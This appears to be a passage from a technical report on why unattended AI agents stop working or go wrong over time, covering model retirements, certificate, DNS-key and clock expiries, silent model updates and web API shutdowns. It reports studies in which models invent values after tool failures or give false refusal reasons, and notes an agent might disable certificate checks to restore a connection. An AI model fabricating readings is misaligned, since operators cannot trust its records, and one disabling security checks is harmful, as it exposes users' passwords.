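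Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again, though it has given no date. Preserving the weights doesn't keep an old agent working, because Agent A needs a computer that has loaded them and answers requests at the address in its settings. Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new releases. If it did bring a model back under its old name, an agent that had kept sending its request every morning might start working again, provided its API key, account and libraries still worked.

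### Shutdown dates that software can read

Most retirement notices are written for people, but OpenAI also publishes the dates in a form that programs can read. It recommends monitoring shutdowns by requesting the list of models from its API, where each entry may include a shutdown_date field. If Agent A used an OpenAI model, its scaffold could check this field every morning and switch to a fallback a month before the date. The old model would still be working then, so the agent could run both models on the same river page and compare their answers.

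The other two providers offer some of the same information. Google introduced lifecycle stages and deprecation timelines for some models in January 2026. Since October 2026, Anthropic's list of models has included each model's line, such as Opus. The list also shows which features a model accepts. A scaffold could use this information to look for a newer model in the same line instead of depending on a name its operator chose years earlier.

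The shutdown date field is optional, so a model without a date may still be shut down. Shutdown dates can also change. Users in *Deprecation notice* recorded a shutdown date of 16 January 2026 for codex-mini-latest but found the model still working four days later. OpenAI's deprecation history lists the shutdown date as 12 February. A scaffold that switches models early loses little if the shutdown is delayed, as long as its fallback works.

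A fixed fallback model also goes out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol still had no retirement date by then, so an agent that had switched to it would have gained time. To last through several retirements, the scaffold would have to choose a new model each time and adapt its requests to that model.

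## Expiry dates in certificates, protocols and clocks

Agent B's model has no retirement date, but both agents rely on digital certificates, encryption standards, login credentials and clocks, many of which stop working on a date set years earlier. People who keep their software up to date rarely notice, because the replacements arrive in ordinary updates. An abandoned agent keeps working past these dates only if its updates still install automatically.

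### How a program checks a website

A certificate is a small file that ties a website's name to an encryption key for a limited period. Organisations called certificate authorities check who controls a name and then sign the certificate. When an agent's browser opens an angling club's website, the check goes roughly like this:

1. The website sends its own certificate, usually with one or more intermediate certificates.
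2. The browser follows the signatures upwards. The intermediate certificate's key signed the club's certificate, and a root certificate's key signed the intermediate one.
3. The browser looks for that root in its root store, a list of trusted roots that came with the browser or the operating system. If no chain of signatures leads to a root on the list, the connection fails.
4. The browser compares the start and end dates in the certificates with the machine's clock. Programs differ on whether they also check the root's own end date.
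5. The browser checks that the certificate covers the address it asked for. It may also check whether the authority has cancelled the certificate early.
6. The website proves that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the exchange.

The club has to renew the certificate in step 1, while the agent's machine needs a suitable root and the correct time. An agent that only visits websites therefore needs no certificate of its own, but its root store has to keep up with the roots websites use.

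One machine can have several root stores. Chrome has its own, many Python programs use the list in the certifi package, and other programs use the operating system's. Agent A's scaffold could therefore lose its connection to the model while the browser still opened every page. Pinning certifi makes this more likely, because it also stops the scaffold from getting new roots.

### What happened when old certificates expired

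Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, began in 2015 with a root that most devices didn't have yet, so an older authority vouched for it with a root called DST Root CA X3. That older root expired on 30 September 2021. Up-to-date browsers kept working because they already had Let's Encrypt's own root. But programs built on OpenSSL 1.0.2, an old version of a common encryption library, could fail even if they had the new root, because they followed the chain that the website sent to the expired root instead of stopping at the trusted one. Fortinet and Shopify were among the companies that reported problems.

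Old Android phones kept access for longer. Versions before 7.1.1, which was released in December 2016, lacked the new root, but Android ignores the expiry date of a root in its store. Let's Encrypt therefore arranged a special signature from the expired root. The signature lasted until 30 September 2024, though Let's Encrypt stopped including it by default in February 2024. A phone with no updates since 2016 thus kept access to these websites for seven or eight years, and could keep it longer if its owner installed a browser with its own root store. Without the special signature, the phone would have lost access about three years earlier.

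Certificates inside a product can also expire. Firefox used a root certificate to verify add-ons and other signed content, and it expired on 14 March 2025. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, warned that add-ons and copy-protected video could stop working in versions before 128, except updated editions of the long-support version 115. Websites still opened because this root was not used to verify website certificates. An agent that controlled an old Firefox through an add-on could have lost the add-on while the browser otherwise seemed to work.

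Five days earlier, on 9 March, Google's second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audio devices, which play media through a television or loudspeaker, had stopped accepting video and music from phones. An intermediate certificate that proved their identity had expired after ten years, so apps treated them as untrusted. Google began sending out a fix within days, and devices that were still connected could install it automatically. Owners who had tried a factory reset couldn't set the device up again until Google had also updated its app. An unattended Chromecast had a good chance of recovering, but only because Google was still willing to repair a product it had stopped selling years before.

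### Agents that serve a website

An agent needs its own certificate if other computers connect to it securely by name, for example to read results it publishes on a web page or to notify it when something changes. Such an agent has a much tighter deadline than one that only connects to other computers.

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted in April 2025 to shorten the maximum life of public website certificates, which was then 398 days. The limit is 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. Authorities will also have to check more often that an applicant controls a domain name. From 2029 they can reuse a check for only ten days.

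If an operator who renews certificates by hand leaves at a random moment, a website with 398-day certificates would keep working for another six and a half months on average. With 47-day certificates, it would keep working for about three and a half weeks on average, and at most 47 days.

Automatic renewal removes this limit while it works. A program on the server contacts the authority, proves that it controls the name (for instance by placing a file at an agreed address on the website), and installs the new certificate. If it renews with a third of the certificate's life remaining, a 47-day certificate needs about 12 renewals a year, none of which requires a person. If renewal breaks for good, the certificate stays valid for at least 16 more days, which gives an attentive operator enough time to respond but makes little difference to an abandoned agent.

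Automatic renewal can keep working for years after an agent is abandoned, but it can fail for reasons outside the certificate. The domain name may lapse because the payment card has expired, or a firewall change may block the certificate authority's check. Sometimes the program saves a new certificate, but the web server keeps using the old one from memory until it restarts. The authority can also change its interface. Let's Encrypt switched off the first version of its renewal protocol in June 2021, and programs that supported only that version could no longer renew certificates without an update.

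The river agency and both clubs run websites, but neither example agent does. If a club's volunteers forget to renew its certificate, Chrome shows a full-page warning instead of the form. The agent may stop there or, if the site permits it, click past the warning. An agent that can edit its scaffold might switch certificate checks off. That would restore the connection, but it would also let anyone able to impersonate the club's website collect the password.

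### The withdrawal of old encryption

The TLS (Transport Layer Security) protocol encrypts these connections. Both sides must support a common version, so an old program cannot connect once a website accepts only newer ones. TLS 1.0 dates from January 1999 and TLS 1.1 from 2006. The main browsers began to disable both in 2020. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, deprecated them in March 2021, about 22 years after TLS 1.0 came out.

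The libraries in today's agents nearly all support TLS 1.2, released in 2008, and TLS 1.3, released in 2018, and neither version has a general withdrawal date. If TLS 1.3 lasted as long as TLS 1.0 did, websites would accept it until about 2040. Quantum computers could shorten that period, because a large enough one could break the public-key methods that TLS has relied on. In November 2024, the American standards agency NIST published a draft plan to disallow those methods after 2035. TLS 1.3 can use replacements, but a program with frozen libraries wouldn't receive them.

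### The new DNS root key

Before a browser can check a website's certificate, it must find the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. It uses a program called a resolver to do the lookup. Many resolvers validate the answers with DNSSEC, a system of signatures in which each level of the directory authenticates the one below. The chain ends at a single root key, which the resolver must already have.

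This key changed on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, from IANA, which manages the DNS root, lists the old key as signing from October 2018 until that day. The new key dates from April 2024. The switch went ahead as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, which runs Japan's .jp domain. The notice relays a 15 October announcement from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the DNS. ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them.

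Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in a German newsletter, found no major disruption from the root-zone key change but describes two complaints in online forums. One administrator reported that validating servers with Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer find signed domains, and that email had got stuck. Another person's ASUS router had only the old key in its built-in software, so lookups failed whenever validation was on. Two forum posts can't show how common the problem was. They also come from people who were watching their machines, and nobody would report the same fault on an abandoned machine.

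Resolvers can learn a new root key automatically, but they trust it only after seeing it in the directory, signed with the old key, for 30 days. IANA published the new key on 11 January 2025, so a resolver that ran continuously had 21 months to learn it. In July 2026, ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had adopted the new one. That figure excludes resolvers that don't report, which may be more likely to be neglected.

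The automatic method can fail on unattended machines because the list of root keys is no longer signed with the old key, so a resolver that has only the old key cannot verify the new one. A server restored today from a 2024 backup would have this problem. Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery*, a Czech news report, warns that a resolver can also lose its record of the new key during a migration or an update.

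Software updates are the other way to deliver the key. A package with the new key for Ubuntu 22.04 entered a testing channel in February 2025, according to Ehrhardt (2025), in *[ubuntu/jammy-proposed] dns-root-data 2024071801~ubuntu0.22.04.1 (Accepted)*. Debian issued one for version 11 that June. Some programs have the key in their own code, so the programs themselves must be updated. In *systemd-resolved*, a work request for a resolver used on many Linux machines, Red Hat asks for both the preinstalled and the built-in keys to be replaced. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, warned of trouble where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration. An agent that wrote such code for itself may have copied in a key that was correct at the time.

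Most agents were probably unaffected, because they use a resolver that an internet provider or data centre maintains. Agent A would be affected only if its server validates answers itself, and Agent B only if its computer or router does. The revocation of the old key on 11 January 2027 should make no difference to either, since any resolver that depends on that key has already failed.

IANA aims to change the root key every three years and plans to generate the next one on 30 April 2027, according to its schedule of *Root KSK Ceremonies*. According to Domain Brief, that key will use a different signature method, and the present one will be phased out in 2029. Very old resolver software may not support the new method, in which case it couldn't use the new key even after learning it.

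### Keys, login tokens and cookies

Agent A also needs a valid API key. OpenAI has let customers set an expiry date on new project keys since 10 September 2026, according to its *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes. Administrators can also set a maximum life, but this limit applies to newly created keys, so it shouldn't stop an agent that already has a key. An expiry date limits how long a thief could use a stolen key, which makes it a sensible precaution for an agent that may one day be unwatched. An operator could also use it to decide in advance when the agent will stop.

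Many other services use pairs of login tokens. An access token typically lasts about an hour, and the program uses a longer-lived refresh token to get the next one. Google cancels refresh tokens that go unused for six months, which won't affect an agent that runs daily unless its machine is off for that long. But if a developer, such as a hobbyist, leaves a Google project in "testing" status, refresh tokens for access to data such as email expire after seven days, and a person has to sign in again.

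Some websites require a code sent to the operator's phone at login. If the operator once entered a code and ticked a box to trust the device, the site stored a cookie that lets the agent log in without a new one. Since 2022, Chrome has capped the life of new cookies at 400 days. A site can extend this by setting the cookie again at each visit, but if the site doesn't, the agent will need a new code within about 13 months.

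### Clocks that run out of numbers

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1 January 1970, UTC (the world's standard time). Older systems keep this number in 32 bits, one of which shows whether it is negative. The largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which the count will reach at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038.

At 03:14:07 UTC on that day, the counter holds a zero followed by 31 ones. One second later, it holds a one followed by 31 zeros, which the computer reads as −2,147,483,648, so the clock shows 20:45:52 on 13 December 1901. Every website certificate then appears to start more than a century in the future, so they all fail step 4 of the certificate check. A scheduler waiting for seven o'clock on 20 January 2038 could wait for 136 years.

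Current 64-bit operating systems use a larger counter, so neither agent's main clock should fail. The old format survives elsewhere, such as in the TIMESTAMP columns of the MySQL database and the software of some home routers. Errors can also start well before 2038, since a program that uses the old counter to calculate a date ten years ahead will go wrong from January 2028. Even a machine with a clock that keeps working may need new root certificates around 2038, because Amazon Root CA 1, which many websites use, expires on 17 January that year.

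The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks over the internet, reaches its limit earlier. It counts seconds from the start of 1900 as an unsigned 32-bit number, which returns to zero at 06:28:16 UTC on 7 February 2036. Well-written programs use the machine's own clock to work out which cycle of the count a timestamp belongs to. A badly written program could set the clock to 1900, and certificate checks would then fail in the same way.

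The original GPS signal gives the week as a 10-bit number, which returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. This happened in August 1999 and April 2019, and will happen again at the end of 20 November 2038. After the 2019 reset, New York City's municipal wireless network was out for more than a week. A receiver's software can also get the week wrong on other dates. Versions of gpsd, a common program for reading GPS receivers, had a bug that would set the date back to March 2002 on 24 October 2021. Its developers released a fix that August, but somebody had to install it. The example agents have no GPS receiver, so they would be affected only if they used a time server that relied on a faulty receiver.

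### Which dates apply to each agent

The table assumes that both agents use current 64-bit systems. Agent A's entries about its model apply in addition to the retirement date that its provider sets.

| Date | What expires or changes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single date | Websites move to roots missing from an old root store | Yes, if updates stop | Yes, if updates stop |
| At most 200 days after issue, falling to 47 from 2029 | Website certificates | Only through the sites it visits, including the model's API | Only through the sites it visits |
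| None set | General withdrawal of TLS 1.2 and 1.3 | Not yet | Not yet |
| 11 October 2026 | DNS root key | Only if its server validates with the old key | Only if its computer or router does |
| About 2029 | Next DNS root key, with a new signature method | Same condition | Same condition |
| Chosen when the key is created | Model's API key | Yes, if the key has a date | No |
| Up to 400 days after the site last set it | Cookie that replaces a phone code | Yes, if a club requires codes | Yes, if a club requires codes |
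| Printed on the card | Payment card | Yes, if a card pays for the server or model | Yes, if a card pays for power or broadband |
| 7 February 2036 | NTP counter | Only with faulty time software | Only with faulty time software |
| 19 January 2038 | 32-bit seconds counter | In old databases or programs | The same, and possibly its router |
| 20 November 2038 | GPS week number | Only through a faulty time server | Only through a faulty time server |

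## What happened to applications when their models were retired or changed

Many developers keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores every saved change (called a commit) with its date, so there is a public record of what happened after models were retired. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits in which developers replaced a retired model. The searches covered 2024 to September 2026 and combined the names of retired models with words such as "migrate" and "deprecated", which produced 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these to a withdrawal by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and measured timing on the 3,933 whose model or service had already shut down.

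Two graduate researchers independently checked the same 300 automatically matched commits and found that only 62% were genuine migrations. The rest updated a list of models, moved to the retired model, or merely contained its name. False matches were more common before the shutdown dates than after them, so the raw data overstated the share of migrations made on time. In the raw data, 72% of migrations came after the shutdown. Corrected for the false matches, the estimate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

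The median for all migrations, early and late, was 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late migrations, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Many developers therefore took longer to replace a retired model than the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises before a retirement.

Popular projects migrated late as often as obscure ones. In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

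### Whether longer notice helps

The table shows the share of late migrations for each withdrawal with a known notice period and at least 20 commits. These shares are not corrected for false matches.

| Model or service | Notice in days | Commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
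| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim concludes that notice length is the policy most clearly associated with whether applications break. In a regression on individual commits, notice about 2.7 times as long went with roughly three-quarters lower odds of a late migration. But the 750 commits about Claude Sonnet 4 all had the same 62 days' notice, so they are much weaker evidence about notice periods than 750 separate retirements would be. The correlation across whole events, rather than commits, is moderate and could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

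Much of the pattern comes from the Assistants API. On average, 89% of migrations were late for the six withdrawals with two to four months' notice, and 77% for the five with six to eight months' notice. The Assistants API's 14% is far lower, but probably too low, because OpenAI shut the service down on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim stopped collecting commits, and most of the late migrations hadn't happened yet. If they arrive as slowly as elsewhere, the share will rise to a little over a third. Developers also had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API, which may have made them plan ahead.

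### The size of the repair

In 94% of migrations, developers edited source code, which means they had written the model's name into the program itself. In the other 6%, they changed only settings or documentation files. In 26% of migrations, they had to change the name in three or more files. Agent A keeps its snapshot's name in its settings, so it is unusually easy to repair.

Replacing an agent's model takes more work than replacing the model in an application that only sends prompts. The median migration changed five files and added 63 lines in applications with agents or tools, compared with two files and six lines in prompt-only applications. Applications with agents or tools migrated late about as often as the others (72% compared with 73%). Some of the extra work comes from settings that the new model rejects, which 7.5% of all the commits mention.

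In only 3% of migrations, developers had already prepared for a change of model by sending requests through an intermediate layer that can pass them to different providers. The layer made the change simpler, but someone still had to make it, and 70% of these migrations were late.

People who build automations without writing code face the same problem. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date, and told them to choose a replacement.

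### What late repairs show about abandonment

Kim's data leave out projects that nobody repaired and those whose developers changed the model without naming it in the commit message. Fewer than 1% of the matched projects carry GitHub's "archived" label, but owners often abandon a project without adding it. The study therefore doesn't establish what share of applications stopped working for good when their models were retired. Counting the applications that were never repaired would raise the share that missed the deadline above 82%.

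A migration after the shutdown also doesn't prove that the application broke. The study's abstract says that late migrations came "after the application had started failing", but the two researchers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a running application. They classed 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying a list of models. Some developers may have switched models before the shutdown and removed the old name later. There is direct evidence of a late repair to a running application in about a third of all genuine migrations (40% of 82%). The true figure is probably higher, because commit messages often leave out the symptom.

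Even with these limits, the study suggests that few operators will prepare an agent for its model's retirement before they leave. Most developers in the data acted late even though they cared enough to repair their projects, and operators who are losing interest in an agent are unlikely to do better.

### Failures disguised as answers

Many programs catch the error from a request to a retired model and substitute a default value, which the rest of the program may treat as the model's answer. Since every request to the retired model fails, these programs use the default every time.

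The two researchers found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8%. Some of these applications gave users an apologetic chat message, an empty result or a demonstration mode instead of a real answer. In one, "breed identification always returned 'Golden Retriever'". Another developer wrote that an application's AI analysis had failed silently for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

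The 8% covers only failures that somebody noticed and fixed. The share is probably higher among abandoned applications, since an operator is more likely to come back after a crash than after a plausible wrong answer.

Agent A's model controls every click, so the agent can't submit anything once the model is gone. A cheaper design might use the model only to read the river level and use ordinary code to submit the forms. If that code reused the last good reading after an error, it would send both clubs that old reading every morning until the money for the server ran out.

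### Models that change under the same name

A hosted model can also change while keeping the same API name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four models in September 2025 by asking them to judge start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the test. The fourth was still available under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk by about a fifth.

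The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, according to a later account in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). Random variation can't explain a fall this large, because the same version gave inconsistent answers to only 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). A change in formatting could explain it, because the test required code to run exactly as the model returned it.

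Chen, Zaharia and Zou knowingly compared two different versions, so Chishti and colleagues' statement that the fall happened "without any version change" is misleading. The result shows what can happen to a program that uses an alias when the provider points that alias at a new snapshot, but not that a pinned snapshot changed.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, report a similar reversal for the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. They tested it in August and October 2025 on simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August, harmful behaviours such as encouraging the delusion were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. By October, helpful behaviours were more common by a similar margin. This was an improvement, but an agent with instructions tuned to the August model would have had to work with a very different one two months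 later.

### Measuring changes from outside

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these logarithms to monitor 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months.

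The log probabilities vary a little even when the model has not changed, because providers process requests in different batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore compared each token's average log probability across 24 requests with its average across the next 24. They averaged the sizes of these differences over all the tokens, and flagged a change only if the result was both large and far above the endpoint's usual variation. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single extra step of training.

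There were 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The endpoints were observed for a combined 42.8 years, which gives a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, only 37% of endpoints would go 14 months without a change. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints. OpenAI's endpoints were observed for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year.

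Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models on other companies' computers. A host can still change how it runs a model even when its weights are public, for example by storing the parameters less precisely to save money. Agent B avoids this risk because it keeps the model on its own disk, although an update to the program that runs the model could still change its answers.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. The researchers contacted four providers. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse. For an agent that copies a river level, many of the changes probably made no difference.

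Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works without them by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. When the researchers repeat such a prompt with the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model varies between the two tokens, while a slightly altered one tends to give only one. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the earlier rate, but the period was short and the two studies covered different endpoints.

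One of the eight changes matches a public notice from the hosting company Together AI. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine model providers and seven hosting companies. All nine providers offer model names with a date or version, but only five document that customers can pin a snapshot, and only two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently uses. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in 19 months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety tests. Better verification is technically possible, since one hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a code calculated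 from its contents.

Pinning should protect an agent from such changes, but some evidence suggests that pinned snapshots can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an evaluator. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, but eight identical runs in June each showed an effect of exactly zero. The researchers checked the model's name and their procedure, and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. This is a single case, and an unnoticed fault in the experiment could also have produced the zeros. Log probability tracking had found no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025.

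A change can also be temporary. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At their worst, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic eventually fixed the bugs, so an abandoned agent using Claude would have recovered without help, but any false records it had made would have remained.

The model behind a chat service can apparently switch back and forth. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date on 6 of 29 days, and that its other answers changed on the same days. A different model or configuration was probably answering under the same name.

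Newer models aren't reliably better replacements. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that changing the model version in an essay-scoring experiment clearly altered the standard measure of agreement between scorers in four of five comparisons. Agreement improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. An operator who tests one automatic upgrade before abandoning an agent can't assume that the next will work as well.

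### Acting on altered or empty answers

A scaffold usually checks only the form of the model's reply. If the reply contains a valid instruction to enter a river level of 2.4 metres, the scaffold carries it out even if the actual level is 4.2. A changed model can therefore cause false entries for months without triggering an error message.

An empty reply is easier to detect, but scaffolds handle it inconsistently. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examined 12 reports of empty replies. Four ended in a crash and three in a silent error. In one case, Google's Gemini-CLI dropped the user's latest instruction and carried on. Its developers later made it retry the request automatically. A retry works if the fault is brief, but an agent that gets empty replies every time needs a rule for when to stop retrying.

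The model may also invent missing information when a tool returns an empty or damaged result. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* with requests for exact values, such as an account balance or a sensor reading, that the model could get only from a tool. They made every tool call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value that the result didn't support, or refused and gave a false reason.

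The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was dishonest in 14% of cases under typical instructions. The rate was 45% when the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, 19% when results were outdated or expired, 8% when they were empty, and zero when the tool reported an error. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and newer ones may do better, but *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also found that partial data led to more invention than a clear refusal. Across its tests, 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident invented answer.

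Code that an agent writes can hide a fault in the same way. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), models wrote data-analysis code that used the wrong column name and suppressed the resulting error, so it reported zero customers or an average of 0.0 instead of stopping.

For either example agent, the dangerous case is a river page that loads without an error but no longer contains a current figure. The model may then take a plausible number from the agent's notes on earlier days, which the scaffold saves as today's reading. The next morning, the notes contain an invented figure that looks like a measurement. An operator who compared the log with the river would notice within days, but an abandoned agent could continue until something else stopped it.

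Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14% to under 1% by adding one sentence that instructed the model to state, before answering, whether it had retrieved the value. The scaffold can read that statement and leave the forms blank when retrieval fails. This works only if the model detects that the value is missing, so it wouldn't catch a changed model that reads the wrong number and reports a successful retrieval. To catch that, the scaffold could give the model a saved copy of an old river page each morning and stop the agent if the answer was wrong.

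## Shutdowns and breaking changes of web services that agents use as tools

Many agents get information or act through web services, such as search engines, weather feeds or payment systems. They reach these services through APIs, which the owners can change or shut down, just as a provider can retire a model. The two example agents mostly avoid this risk because they work through a browser. The only such API they use is Agent A's connection to its model.

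### How a call breaks

Suppose the river agency also offered its readings through an API. A program would send a request to a fixed address, with the number of a measuring station and a key that identifies the customer. The request might be `GET /v1/levels?station=12` and the reply `{"level": 2.4}`. After an overhaul, the agency might expect `GET /v2/readings?station_id=12` and reply `{"level": 240}`. The table shows how each change alone would affect a program that nobody had updated.

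| Part | Before | After | What the old program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | `/v1/levels` | `/v2/readings` | A "not found" error |
| Key | The program sends the key itself | The program must trade the key for an hourly token | An "unauthorised" error |
| Request format | `station=12` | `station_id=12` | A "bad request" error, or the level at some default station |
| Reply format | 2.4, in metres | 240, in centimetres | No error, and a level 100 times too high |

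An agent's model usually writes only part of a request to a web service. The scaffold describes each tool to the model, the model replies with a tool's name and the values to send, and the scaffold adds the address and the key. The model can correct its own values on the next attempt, but the agent can fix an old address in the scaffold's code only if it can edit that code.

### How often web APIs change or disappear

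There seems to be no general yearly failure rate for web APIs, but their published descriptions show how common breaking changes are. Many developers write these descriptions in a standard format called OpenAPI and keep them on GitHub. Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022), in *To deprecate or to simply drop operations?*, compared successive versions of 41,627 such descriptions. In 24.6% of the APIs, developers removed operations (the individual things a program can ask an API to do) without first marking them as deprecated. They gave this warning before a removal in only 0.6%.

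Developers eventually removed about 15% of all the operations. But half of the removals came within ten days after the operation first appeared, so many of these APIs were probably still in development and had no outside users. Developers also reversed 11% of the removals, typically within two days, so an agent that retries daily would survive these interruptions.

Version numbers give little warning of breaking changes. Under semantic versioning, the first number in a version such as 2.3.1 is the major number, which developers should raise whenever a change could break other people's programs. *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024) examined 3,075 APIs that used the scheme, with histories up to January 2024. About 70% had made at least one breaking change. (The paper's own figure of 81% includes changes that break only some programs.) Of the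 APIs with breaking changes, only 24% always raised the major number.

Breaking changes appeared in 54% of major version changes, 50% of minor ones and 51% of patches, so a scaffold that accepted minor updates and refused major ones would gain almost no protection. A scaffold also can't pin a web API as it would a library, because the old version works only while its owner keeps it running. But a breaking change harms an agent only if the agent uses the part that changed.

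ToolBench, a test of how well models use tools, relied on a large collection of live web APIs. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) retried those APIs some months after ToolBench's release, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the API was unavailable, and some because it refused access. A model wrote the calls, so its mistakes may have caused a few of the failures. *SEAL* (2024) also found ToolBench "highly unstable". ProgrammableWeb, a directory of more than 19,000 web APIs, listed thousands that no longer existed by 2019, according to API Evangelist's *The Many Ways in Which APIs Are Taken Away* (2019). The directory closed in October 2022 (API Evangelist, *ProgrammableWeb*).

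Biologists have the longest records of how web services survive, because their journals publish hundreds of online tools a year. *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services* (Kern, Fehlmann and Keller, 2020) checked 2,396 of these tools over 133 days. About 90% of the tools from 2019 and 2020 were accessible, but only about 50% of those from 2010. If the losses were steady, about 6% of the surviving tools disappeared each year. Many of the surviving tools were unreliable, and only 31% of all the tools worked at every check.

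A web service that is still online may no longer work. In *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology*, Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues (2011) found 72% of 927 services at their published addresses but could confirm that only 45% worked. They couldn't test another 33%, often because there was no example data. Of the scientists who answered their survey, 78% said that only students and researchers without permanent posts had developed their service. Companies have paid staff to maintain their APIs, but they also have commercial reasons to close them.

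### The end of the Bing Search APIs

Microsoft's Bing Search APIs let other companies' programs, including agents, search the web. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would retire them 91 days later, on 11 August, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11*. The notice covered both new and existing customers. But larger customers such as the search engine DuckDuckGo would reportedly keep their access, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*.

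Microsoft recommended a replacement within Azure AI Agents, its own service for building agents. PPC Land put the extra cost of switching at 40% to 483%. Operators had three months to choose a new service, pay for it and adapt the scaffold. An abandoned agent would have lost its search tool in August. It might have kept running, because its model could still answer from what it learned in training. An agent that wrote a weekly news summary, for example, could have continued with old or invented news.

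Owners can also cut developers off from an API by raising its price. In 2023, Twitter ended most free access to its API, and Reddit introduced charges that led several popular apps to close. API Evangelist argues that developers more often lose an API through prices, usage limits and errors than through an announced closure.

### Revisions of the Model Context Protocol

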